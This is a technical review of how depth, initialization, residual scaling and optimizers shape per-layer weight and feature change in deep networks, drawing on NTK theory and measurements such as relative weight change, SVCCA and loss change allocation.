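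If χ = 0.9, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent, of the signal remains after 50 layers. If all layers also have the same width, learning rate and input size, plain gradient descent moves the early weights only 7 percent as far per step as the weights near the output. This vanishing gradient problem produces the pattern that Agrawal and colleagues reported, in which weights change least in early layers. If χ = 1.1, the gradient explodes instead, growing to about 11 times its original size after 50 layers, and the early weights move most.

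The layers whose features change most need not be the ones whose weights change most. A small change in an early layer's features passes forward through the same random matrices, so its squared length is also multiplied by about χ at each layer. At χ = 1.1, the length of the change grows about 11-fold over 50 layers. Features then change most in the later layers, even though weights change most in the early ones.

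### Which initializations keep χ near 1

χ depends on the nonlinearity and the initial weights. Let each weight have variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) shows that a ReLU layer without biases multiplies the squared length of the forward signal by σ_w²/2 on average. The backward signal changes by the same factor because about half of the units are off and pass no gradient. He initialization sets σ_w² = 2, so χ = 1.

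LeCun initialization sets σ_w² = 1, as in SP, so χ is ½. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness in deep learning* that a ReLU network then loses half of its signal energy in every layer, which makes deep networks hard to train. The missing factor of two only changed a constant in the width formulas, but over 50 layers it shrinks the signal to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original length.

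However, this loss doesn't make the early layers move less than the later ones. A layer's weight gradient has size ‖δ‖‖z‖, where z is the layer's input. In a plain ReLU network, z shrinks toward the output as fast as δ shrinks toward the input, so all the hidden layers receive equally tiny gradients. In a 50-layer network, for example, the squared signal reaching layer 10 has halved about 10 times on the way forward and 40 times on the way back. For layer 40, it has halved about 40 times on the way forward and 10 times on the way back, which gives the same total.

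Early layers fall behind only if the forward signal persists while the backward signal fades. This can happen in networks with biases and the tanh nonlinearity, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The biases keep the forward signal from dying out and the squashing keeps it from exploding, so its size stabilizes even if χ is far from 1. Theorists call such networks ordered if χ is below 1, chaotic if it is above 1, and critical if it equals 1. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, use σ_w² = 1 (ordered), 5 (chaotic) and 3.44 (critical), with biases of variance 1.

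Residual networks can also keep χ near 1 in another way. Each block adds the output of a small subnetwork, called a branch, to the signal that skips past it. If an untrained branch typically has scale s relative to its input, χ is about 1 + s². With L blocks and s = 1/√L, the squared gradient grows by at most a factor of e over the whole network, so the gradient itself grows by no more than 65 percent.

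Many residual networks normalize the signal inside each branch but don't scale the branches down. In a simple model of such a network, every branch adds the same amount to a growing signal, so χ is about 1 + 1/ℓ at block ℓ. The gradient then grows toward the early blocks, and at the first of 50 blocks it is about seven times as large as at the last.

Adam removes most of these differences, and so does rotational equilibrium in layers with normalization and weight decay. With batch normalization, the initial variance of the weights no longer sets χ. Vanishing gradients therefore explain slow early layers well in deep, plain networks trained by gradient descent, but less well in the batch-normalized ResNet-18 and VGG-19 that Agrawal and colleagues tested.

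In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) show how large the effect can be in plain networks. They trained width-128 networks on CIFAR-10 at increasing depths. Without skip connections, gradients vanished and the deeper networks made little progress. Greater width reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Residual networks with branches scaled by 1/√L improved with depth on both training and test images.

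### The feature speed formula

Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, give an exact expression for how fast a layer's features change under gradient descent with very small steps. Let f_v be the features of layer v, and b_v the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. Let g_ℓ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of layer ℓ, and η_ℓ that layer's learning rate. A dot marks a rate of change. The derivation takes three lines:

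1. Only the weights in layers up to v affect f_v, so by the chain rule ḟ_v = −Σ η_ℓ J_ℓ g_ℓ, where the sum runs over ℓ ≤ v and J_ℓ is the derivative of f_v with respect to the weights of layer ℓ.
2. The chain rule also gives g_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ b_v, so taking the inner product with −b_v gives −b_v · ḟ_v = Σ η_ℓ ‖g_ℓ‖².
3. The left-hand side equals ‖b_v‖ ‖ḟ_v‖ cos θ_v, where θ_v is the angle between ḟ_v and −b_v. Dividing gives

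‖ḟ_v‖ = Σ η_ℓ ‖g_ℓ‖² / (‖b_v‖ cos θ_v), summed over ℓ ≤ v

The numerator is the rate at which the layers up to v lower the loss. In the denominator, ‖b_v‖ measures how strongly the loss responds to the features of layer v. Chizat and Netrapalli call θ_v the backward-feature angle. Its cosine is 1 when the features move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and close to 0 when most of their movement is perpendicular to that direction.

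We can check the formula on the one-neuron network f = a·w·x from the first section. With a = 2, w = 1, x = 1 and a target of 3, the error is −1, so the gradient is −2 with respect to w and −1 with respect to a. The hidden feature w·x has b = −2, so its speed is 4/2 = 2 when the learning rate is 1. The output has b = −1 and a speed of (4 + 1)/1 = 5, which matches the NTK at these values. Both cosines are 1 because the feature and the output are single numbers, so neither has a perpendicular direction to move in.

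When the cosine is small, the features have to move further to reduce the loss by the same amount. Suppose a layer has 100 features, but training can move them in only 10 directions, all equally easily. A randomly oriented b_v has about a tenth of its squared length in those directions, so the cosine is about √0.1, or 0.32. The features then have to move about three times as far as they would if they could follow −b_v exactly.

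In a deep ReLU network, the random matrices stretch a few directions and shrink most others, and the imbalance grows with every layer. Chizat and Netrapalli show that in very wide, fully connected ReLU networks with He initialization, cos θ_ℓ falls as 1/√ℓ if every layer contributes equally to lowering the loss. In residual networks with branches scaled by 1/√L or less, each block changes the signal only slightly, and the cosine stays of order one at any depth. They prove this for linear residual networks, and their experiments with ReLU are consistent with it.

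### Feature change at different depths

Assume that every layer contributes equally to the fall in the loss. This holds for the hidden layers of a ReLU network with He initialization, equal widths and a single learning rate, because their gradients all have about the same size. The numerator of the formula then grows in proportion to v, while ‖b_v‖ stays about the same. Feature speed grows as v × √v = v^1.5 in the fully connected network, and as v in the residual one:

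| Layer | Weight change | Feature change, fully connected | Feature change, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 16 |

All values are relative to layer 4. In the table, the weights move by the same amount in every layer, and the effective updates from each layer's own weights are also equal. The later features change more because they also receive the changes from every layer before them. Feature change should therefore increase toward the output even if the early layers are learning as much as the later ones. This accumulation can't explain a rise in weight change, which is what Agrawal and colleagues measured.

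The formula holds at any point in training, but the results for the cosine apply only at initialization and to a single input. Chizat and Netrapalli also note that the formula covers gradient descent but not methods such as Adam, and that it does not apply inside residual blocks.

Depth can therefore make a network less lazy. Under μP, which uses small output weights, the features in a ReLU network's last hidden layer move about √L times as far for the same fall in the loss. Limiting how fast these features move slows the fall in the loss, so Chizat and Netrapalli suggest making the output weights √L times as large.

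### The ratio of depth to width

Depth also weakens the argument that wide networks have a constant NTK. With He initialization, a ReLU layer of width n multiplies the squared signal by a random factor with mean 1. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* gives the factor's mean square as 1 + 5/n. Over L layers, the mean square of the product of these factors is (1 + 5/n)^L, or about exp(5L/n). The standard deviation of the final squared signal is therefore 23 percent of its mean for 10 layers of 1,000 units, and more than three times its mean for 50 layers of 100 units.

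The NTK varies in a similar way. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected ReLU networks of depth L and width n, the mean of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of K(x, x) grows like exp(5L/n), up to constant factors. If depth and width increase together, the kernel stays random no matter how large the network gets.

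Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first training step on one example. With d inputs and learning rate η, the average relative change is about

η × L²/(nd) × exp(5L/n)

The kernel's size is proportional to L, so η has to fall as 1/L to keep the change in the output constant. The kernel's relative change is then about L/n for a fixed number of inputs, as long as L/n is small. At a fixed depth, this goes to zero as the width grows, as in the usual theory of lazy training. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds the same ratio in the corrections to a trained network's predictions.

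Plain ReLU networks become too unstable to train when the depth-to-width ratio L/n is large, so increasing it is not a practical way to escape laziness. Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a useful middle range where the ratio is small but not zero and the kernel can still adapt to the data. Their theorems cover only initialization and the first step. The result also depends on width and depth growing together. St-Arnaud and colleagues study networks whose width grows much faster than their depth, so L/n goes to zero. In that limit, the kernel stays deterministic even as depth increases.

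Initialization matters too. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that the kernel's variance grew exponentially with L/n in chaotic fully connected networks but stayed small at any depth when the starting weights were small enough. Matveev and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks behave the same way. Their tanh networks had 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels, and learned to tell airplanes from frogs in small photographs. At critical initialization, how much the NTK varied between random starts depended mainly on the ratio of layers to channels. In ordered networks, this variation stayed small.

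During training, the kernel distance S generally rose with this ratio under all three types of initialization. In ordered networks with 256 channels, it grew about tenfold with depth, although the variation at initialization hardly changed. A kernel that is nearly the same for every random start can therefore still change a lot during training. (Matveev and colleagues suggest that slow training in deep ordered networks may contribute, since more steps give the kernel more time to change.)

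Convolutional networks also changed more than fully connected networks with a matching number of inputs per unit. When the ratio was small, the convolutional networks' kernels kept nearly the same shape, but their size changed by an amount comparable to the size of the original kernel. The distance S does not depend on overall size, so using it alone would have made these networks look lazier than they were. The experiments covered one simple task and networks without normalization. They measured the kernel of the whole network, so they do not show which layers caused the change.

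In Hanin and Nica's theory, the sum of 1/n over all hidden layers replaces L/n when the widths differ, so narrower layers contribute more. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers: two with 64 channels, two with 128, four with 256 and eight with 512. If channels are treated as width, the sum is about 0.08, with 40 percent coming from the first two layers and 20 percent from the last eight. This is only a rough extrapolation from fully connected networks, but it suggests that the narrow early layers could be a main source of departure from infinite-width behaviour.

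### How residual networks average out randomness

In a plain network, each layer multiplies the randomness of the layers before it. In a residual network with scaled-down branches, the random contributions add up and partly cancel. Write the signal after block ℓ as

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where F_ℓ is the branch and α sets its scale. At initialization, the L branches contribute in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to about L × L^(−2α) = L^(1−2α). This stays bounded only if α is at least ½.

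*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) and *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) study α = ½ combined with μP. Features still change during training in the limit of infinite width and depth. Yao and colleagues later proved that networks with one weight matrix per block converge to a limit of this kind, and that the error from finite depth shrinks as 1/L.

Extra depth can replace width. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) studies networks of depth L whose blocks average the outputs of M hidden units, with branches scaled by 1/L. For a fixed signal dimension and a fixed number of training steps, the gap between the network and its infinite-size limit is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM). The product LM therefore acts as the effective width, and a very deep network behaves as if it were infinitely wide even with one hidden unit per block. On a small artificial task,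 the measured errors closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). At a depth of 100, this formula gives an error of about 0.024 with one unit per block and 0.004 with 100 units.

At this branch scale, the weights in each block keep moving by a constant amount as the networks grow, so the networks do not become lazy. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) extends the theory to the case where depth, hidden width and signal dimension all go to infinity, and proves that the networks converge to limits with feature learning. So although a large depth-to-width ratio makes plain networks erratic, a residual network with suitably scaled branches can stay predictable and still learn features.

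### Lazy blocks in a network that learns features

Dey and colleagues argue that a residual network can learn features overall while each of its blocks becomes lazy. In their formal definition, a layer with features h is lazy with respect to a set of weights θ, from that layer or earlier ones, if h is not already exactly linear in θ at finite size, and if, when only θ is updated at initialization,

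‖Δh − Δh_lin‖ / ‖Δh_lin‖ → 0 as width and depth go to infinity

Here Δh is the actual change in the features and Δh_lin is the change in their linearization. The first condition excludes cases such as a linear output layer.

They illustrate the definition with a network of width 1 whose branches have two weights each:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) W₂ W₁ h_ℓ

For the L blocks together to change the signal by a constant amount, each should contribute about 1/L, so each weight has to change by about L^(α−1). Updating both weights of one block changes its output by

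L^(−α) (W₂ ΔW₁ + W₁ ΔW₂) h_ℓ + L^(−α) ΔW₁ ΔW₂ h_ℓ

The first part is the change in the linearization and has size L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. The second is the nonlinear part, with size L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). Their ratio scales as L^(α−1). For L = 100, with both weights and the signal equal to 1 at the start:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each weight | 0.1 | 1 |
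| Linear part of the block's change | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nonlinear part | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Nonlinear part relative to linear part | 5% | 50% |

The linear parts are equal, so the blocks contribute about the same amount to the signal in both networks. But at α = 0.5, each block is nearly linear in its weights. With 10,000 blocks, the nonlinear part would be 0.5 percent of the linear part at α = 0.5, compared with 50 percent at α = 1. In simulations of this toy network, Dey and colleagues confirmed that the blocks approach their linearizations at a rate of 1/√L when α = 0.5. Without depth scaling, the network diverged at large depth.

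Chizat calls the same effect the lazy ODE regime, because an infinitely deep residual network follows an ordinary differential equation in which the layer number plays the role of time. Each block is linear in its weight changes, but the network's output is not, because the signal passes through many blocks in turn. A network that is lazy in the usual sense is also lazy in this one, but every block can be lazy while the network as a whole is not.

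This also helps explain why earlier theory did not rule out α = ½. Yao and colleagues note that many analyses use blocks with a single weight matrix applied after the nonlinearity. Such a block is already linear in its own weights, so changing the branch's scale cannot make it more linear. Transformer blocks have several layers of weights and can lose their nonlinearity.

### CompleteP in transformers

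Dey and colleagues use the name CompleteP for the combination of α = 1 and μP's rules for width. CompleteP divides each branch by the depth L. With AdamW, it keeps the learning rate of the hidden weights constant as depth grows, following the general rule that the rate should scale as L^(α−1).

They compared it with SP, μP without depth scaling, and α = 0.5 in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed roughly the same at every depth only with α = 1. *Tensor Programs VI* had reported that α = 0.5 kept the best learning rate stable in its experiments, so the benefit of α = 1 may depend on the architecture.

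The largest models had about 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Compared with μP, the computing needed to reach a given loss changed as follows:

| Shape | α = 0.5 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|
| Best shape: 32 layers, width 1,984 | 19.6% more | 11.8% less |
| Deepest shape: 179 layers, width 832 | 23.7% more | 34.4% less |

CompleteP also performed slightly better on average in tests of reasoning, world knowledge and reading comprehension.

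The savings don't directly measure how much laziness hurts performance. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on two-layer models and used it for the deeper ones, which put μP at a disadvantage because its best learning rate changes with depth. They attribute the growing gap between μP and CompleteP to this poor tuning. Comparing α = 0.5 with α = 1 is closer to a test of lazy blocks. α = 1 clearly did better, but the best learning rate also changed with depth at α = 0.5. Dey and colleagues present laziness as one possible explanation.

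Their other two conditions, a stable start and suitably sized updates from each block, don't require α = 1. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) shows that Scion, a training method that controls the spectral norm of updates, can meet both for any α from ½ to 1. The case for α = 1 therefore depends on its better results and the argument about nonlinearity.

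This form of laziness makes the first residual block as close to linear as the last, because the ratio L^(α−1) depends on the number of blocks but not on a block's position. The effect would be weak in many convolutional networks. ResNet-18, for example, has eight residual blocks, so even if its branches were scaled by 1/√L, the ratio would fall only to about 0.35.

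## Weight change measured in trained convolutional networks

Theory gives reasons for early layers to move either less or more than later ones. The main evidence from convolutional networks comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who trained three networks on four sets of small images. They computed each layer's relative weight change (RWC), which compares its weights with those one epoch earlier.

The three networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-19, both with batch normalization, and AlexNet, a shallower network with five convolutional layers. The four datasets, from easiest to hardest, were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has about as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes instead of ten. Every network trained for 150 epochs by gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. The learning rate stayed constant,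 although lowering it during training would have improved accuracy. Each curve is an average over five random starts.

### Twelve combinations of network and dataset

ResNet-18 has four blocks of four convolutional layers after its input layer. For VGG-19, Agrawal and colleagues call the first four convolutional layers "early", the fifth to about the eleventh "middle", and the rest "later". They chose these boundaries after looking at the curves. In AlexNet, the first convolutional layer is "early", the next two are "middle", and the last two are "later".

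| Network | Dataset | RWC from input to output | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | Rises to block 3, lower in block 4 | 99% |
| ResNet-18 | Fashion-MNIST | Rises to block 3, lower in block 4 | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Rises to block 3, similar in block 4 | 91% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Rises through all four blocks | 64% |
| VGG-19 | MNIST | Highest in the middle, lowest in later layers | 98.5% |
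| VGG-19 | Fashion-MNIST | Highest in the middle, lowest in later layers | 91.6% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Highest in the middle, lowest in early layers | 90.5% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Low in early layers, similar in middle and later ones | 63.6% |
| AlexNet | MNIST | Rises throughout | 98.5% |
| AlexNet | Fashion-MNIST | Rises throughout | 89.5% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | Highest in the middle | 81% |
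| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | Rises throughout | 53% |

The early layers changed less than the middle ones in all twelve combinations. The last layers changed less than the middle ones in six combinations, and in VGG-19 on the two easiest datasets they changed least of all. The amount of change increased steadily from input to output in only four combinations.

The exceptions in VGG-19 may partly result from how RWC measures change. RWC understates low-rank change more in wide layers, and VGG-19's last layers have eight times as many channels as its first.

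### Whether harder tasks recruit later layers

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a network uses its last layers fully only when the task requires it. Results from ResNet-18 and VGG-19 give this idea some support. The last block of ResNet-18 changed about as much as the third block on CIFAR-10, but more than the third on CIFAR-100. Both networks were trained with the same learning rate and weight decay on all four datasets, so those settings can't explain the difference.

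AlexNet fits less well. Its last layers changed most on MNIST, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to its small size, arguing that a shallow network needs all its layers even for digits. But then it should need them at least as much on CIFAR-10, where the last layers changed less than the middle ones. AlexNet's learning rate also differed between datasets, from 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. With batches of 128 images, weight decay alone would produce an RWC of about 4.6 percent per epoch on MNIST and 0.04 percent on CIFAR-10. AlexNet's results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the task.

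Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly and confidently, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero. That would lower RWC in every layer on easy tasks, and in ResNet-18 and VGG-19, RWC was generally lower on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. But this doesn't explain why RWC drops most in the last layers. A direct test of the recruitment idea would be to freeze the last layers and check whether accuracy falls more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

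### Whether a still layer is near its optimum

The other part of their interpretation, that a layer with a low RWC is close to its optimum, is weaker. At a constant learning rate, weights keep moving even around an optimum because each batch of images gives a slightly different gradient. A layer can therefore have a high RWC at its optimum if its gradients vary widely between batches, or a low RWC far from its optimum if its gradients are small.

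Normalization and weight decay weaken the connection further. Kosson and colleagues point out that layers can reach rotational equilibrium whether or not the loss has converged.

Before equilibrium, the weights of different layers can rotate at very different rates. In *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2023) cite a measurement in an AlexNet with batch normalization, where the ratio of gradient size to weight size varied up to 250-fold between layers after a single step. They explain that in an untrained ReLU network with batch normalization and no skip connections, gradients grow by a factor of about 1.21 with each layer toward the input. At that rate, they would grow about 17-fold from the last of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers to the first. The early layers should therefore move most at the start of training, which is the opposite of what Agrawal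 and colleagues saw over the whole run.

A large first step can reverse the order, however. Suppose an early layer and a later layer both start with weights of length 1, and their gradients have lengths 17 and 1:

1. With a learning rate of 1, the steps have lengths 17 and 1. They are perpendicular to the weights, so the squared lengths of the weights grow to 1 + 17² = 290 and 1 + 1² = 2.
2. Longer weights have proportionally smaller gradients, so the next step, relative to the weights, is 17/290, or 6 percent, in the early layer and 1/2, or 50 percent, in the later one.

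The early layer started out turning 17 times as fast as the later layer and now turns about one-eighth as fast. In this example, the later layer becomes the faster one at any learning rate above 1/√17, or about 0.24. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand prove that the layers' relative step sizes eventually become equal at any constant learning rate, even without weight decay, provided that each layer's gradient changes only because its weights grow. But they warn that after a bad first step, this can take longer than any realistic training run.

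Weight decay speeds up the recovery. With the VGG-19 settings of Agrawal and colleagues, and again assuming batches of 128, decay shrinks weights 17-fold in about 30 epochs, so an oversized first step could slow early layers for perhaps a fifth of the run. Agrawal and colleagues did not report gradients or weight sizes, so it is hard to know whether this happened. An oversized first step can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet's first layer also changed less than its middle layers, and AlexNet has no batch normalization.

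Each architecture also had only one width, which rules out the comparison across widths that could have shown whether these networks were lazy.

### A follow-up with the opposite result

The pattern did not fully hold when the network and training method changed. In *WeightScale*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 and a deeper network, EfficientNet-B4, for 25 epochs with Adam on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Because the networks had so many layers, they used a clustering algorithm to group layers with similar relative weight change (RWC) curves.

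In ResNet-50, RWC fell toward the output on CIFAR-10 but rose sharply on CIFAR-100. The researchers again attribute the difference to task difficulty, and the comparison is fairly clean because the network and settings were the same. But in the earlier study, RWC had risen toward the output in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network, optimizer and length of training all changed between the two studies, so any of them could have caused the reversal.

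The EfficientNet results are harder to use. The network has several kinds of convolutional layer, and *WeightScale* presents the kind with the most interesting trend for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN these were depthwise layers, which filter each channel separately, and the early and middle ones changed most. On CIFAR-100 they were pointwise layers, which mix channels at a single position, and the later ones changed most. Because the layer type changed along with the difficulty of the task, these results can't separate the effects of the two. The paper also describes the differences in RWC between layers as quite small.

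### The order in which features settle

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, studied when each layer reaches its final state by comparing its features during training with its features at the end. They represented each unit by its responses to a set of images and discarded directions with very little variation. They then found the linear combinations of units that correlated best between the two versions of the layer, and averaged those correlations.

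In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, features generally settled earlier in layers closer to the input, except in the very last layers. Raghu and colleagues therefore froze the layers one after another to save computation. In a ten-layer network, for example, the first layer would stop training after a tenth of the run and the second after a fifth. Freezing layers this way also appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

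Some of this order would appear in any network, because later layers take their input from earlier ones and their features generally keep changing until the earlier features stop. The method may also make the first layer appear to settle earlier than it does. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image computes a weighted sum of 27 numbers. If a layer has 27 linearly independent filters, a linear transformation can turn its outputs before ReLU into those of any other such layer, trained or random. Because the method's similarity score is unaffected by linear transformations, the two layers would score as almost identical. ReLU weakens this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

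Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that early layers tend to converge faster than later ones, and called this layer convergence bias. They argue that the loss is flatter around the solutions that early layers reach, which makes these layers' gradients more stable and lets them train faster. In their account, early layers also tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the target function, while later layers tend to learn the finer detail.

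*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the statistical distribution of a layer's weights, which settled sooner and stayed closer to the initial distribution in earlier layers. This is weak evidence that the individual weights moved little, because training can rearrange a layer's weights completely without changing their distribution.

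### Fast at first, then apparently still

A layer that converges quickly can have the lowest RWC for most of training. Suppose an early layer moves by 40 percent of its size in the first epoch, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and so on, always in the same direction. A later layer moves by 1 percent in every epoch, each time in a new random direction. (Take the size of both layers' weights as constant.)

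| | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| RWC in epoch 1 | 40% | 1% |
| RWC in epoch 10 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Average RWC over 150 epochs | 0.5% | 1% |
| Distance from initialization after 150 epochs | 80% | 12% |

The early layer has a lower RWC from the seventh epoch on and a lower average RWC, even though it has moved more than six times as far. A plot of all 150 epochs would show a brief spike at the start and then a nearly flat line.

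*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) shows the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 after 13, 42 and 1,000 epochs. The filters change only slightly between these points, which fits the idea that early layers barely move. However, the comparison starts at epoch 13, so the filters may have formed before then.

Another experiment suggests that early layers change a lot at the start of training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, measured the angle between a ResNet-18's weights at consecutive training steps. The early layers went through a long initial phase of large changes in direction. Large steps don't prove that a layer is learning, since they also occur when normalized weights start below their equilibrium size. But the early layers' features also changed, and their responses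 to clean and corrupted versions of the same image became less alike as training went on. When the researchers froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 early in training, its accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 39.2 to 42.5 percent. Freezing the early layers of a smaller network, MobileNetV2, lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 0.4 percentage points. The later movement of early layers seems to add little to accuracy on clean images, even though it changes what those layers compute.

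Weights can keep changing after the pattern of active units has stabilized. In *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), the pattern stabilized earlier than the weights in every experiment except one on MNIST, typically by a factor of more than three. This factor isn't a ratio of times, because it compares curves that the paper rescales separately.

### How far each layer turns from its start

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured the distance between each layer's current and initial weights, which the RWC studies did not measure. They trained networks of about 11 to 32 layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo dataset.

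With plain stochastic gradient descent, the weights in the first layers usually rotated further than those in the last layers, but adaptive methods such as Adam reversed this pattern. In one of the networks, Adam's running estimates of gradient size differed far more between layers than within them. Whether the early or late layers change more may therefore depend as much on the optimizer as on the network.

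When they added weight decay to gradient descent, the weights in all layers reached a cosine distance of about 1 from their starting values. Agrawal and colleagues also trained with gradient descent and weight decay. Their networks and learning-rate schedule were different, but the early layers of their ResNet-18 and VGG-19 probably ended up as far from their starting directions as the later layers did, even though the early layers had lower RWC. That fits the earlier calculation that decay would leave almost nothing of ResNet-18's original weights.

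Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also controlled how fast each layer's weights rotated, making the first layers faster, the last layers faster, or neither. Nearly all settings reached about 100 percent accuracy on the training images, even when the weights rotated only slightly, as lazy training would allow. Accuracy on new images differed by up to 30 percentage points. It was highest when almost all layers reached a cosine distance of 1, and lower when the weights rotated little.

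To see how rotation affects features, they trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, where each hidden unit's weights can be viewed as an image. After a small rotation, the random starting pattern was still clearly visible behind a faint learned one. After a rotation close to 1, no trace of the starting pattern remained. This is better evidence of feature learning than RWC provides, although the network was much simpler than a convolutional one.

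### A recent measurement, and what the starting sizes explain

Few per-layer measurements of weight change in convolutional networks date from 2025 or 2026, and most appear in studies of other topics. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, ranks the layers of already trained networks by gradient size, adjusted for the memory each layer needs. Less than a quarter of the layers account for half the total, and in MobileNetV2 the highest-ranked layers are near the output. Because of the memory adjustment, the ranking shows which layers are memory-efficient to train, and only indirectly which ones would move.

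Leutenegger (2026), *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, compares networks with brain recordings, and an appendix reports how far each layer's weights moved in a network with three convolutional layers and batch normalization. After 40 epochs of training with Adam on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance from initialization was 29 percent in the first layer, 90 percent in the second and 119 percent in the third.

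This looks like the familiar pattern, but the starting weights explain nearly all of it. The network used the default initialization of PyTorch, a standard software library, which gives each weight a typical size of one over the square root of three times the number of inputs. Multiplying that size by the relative distance gives the typical distance that a single weight moved:

| Layer | Inputs per filter | Typical starting weight | Distance from initialization | Typical movement of one weight |
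|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.111 | 29.4% | 0.033 |
| 2 | 288 | 0.034 | 90.4% | 0.031 |
| 3 | 576 | 0.024 | 119.2% | 0.029 |

In absolute terms, weights moved almost equally far in all three layers, and slightly further in the first. This is expected with Adam, which gives every weight steps of similar size. The first layer's relative distance is small because its filters have few inputs and therefore start with large weights.

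The difference still affects what the network computes, because the same absolute movement changes the direction of a large filter less than that of a small one. But it can be explained without assuming that the first layer received a weaker training signal or reached its optimum sooner. A distance of 29 percent is also not negligible. The figures come from a single run of one small network, so we can't tell from them how general this explanation is. It also doesn't directly apply to the main results of Agrawal and colleagues, who did not use Adam.

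### Which layers lower the loss

*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation, which, unlike these measurements, shows whether a layer's movement helped lower the training loss. The method divides each change in the loss among the weights. For a small step, a weight's share is its movement multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. A negative share means that the movement lowered the loss. A layer's contribution is the sum of its weights' shares over all steps.

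For real steps, this is too crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Lan and colleagues therefore average the gradient at the beginning, middle and end of the step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. The one-neuron network f = a·w·x shows the difference. With x = 1 and a target of 3, its step from a = 2 and w = 1 to a = 2.2 and w = 1.4 lowers the squared loss from 0.5 to 0.0032:

| | Early weight w | Later weight a | Sum |
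|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start only | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Average over the step | −0.390 | −0.106 | −0.497 |

In the first version, the contributions of the two weights add up to twice the actual fall in the loss. In the second, they add up to exactly the actual fall, and 79 percent of it comes from the early weight. If the error is still too large in a real network, Lan and colleagues split the step into smaller pieces. They compute all these gradients on the whole training set, which is slow, but using only the batch that produced a step would exaggerate how much that step reduced the loss.

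They applied the method to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. On an average step, just over half of the weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss. Over ten complete runs, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss, while all the other layers lowered it.

Gradient descent can move a whole layer the wrong way on average, and Lan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the layer lags behind the others. Weights oscillate during training, as if rolling from side to side in a valley. Climbing one side raises the loss, and rolling back should lower it again. But if the other layers have meanwhile made that side less steep, rolling back lowers the loss by less than the climb raised it.

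They tested this idea by changing the momentum of the last layer. A momentum of 0.9 means each update relies on gradients that are nine steps old on average. As they reduced this delay to zero in the last layer only, that layer's contribution went almost linearly from harmful to very helpful, and the layers next to it began to do harm. This supports the explanation for the last layer, but it doesn't show that the first layer does harm for the same reason.

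The effect also depends on the network and optimizer. All layers helped in LeNet and in a fully connected network on MNIST. In another convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the last layer did harm with gradient descent, but no layer did harm with Adam. In the ResNet-20, the first layer still did harm with Adam.

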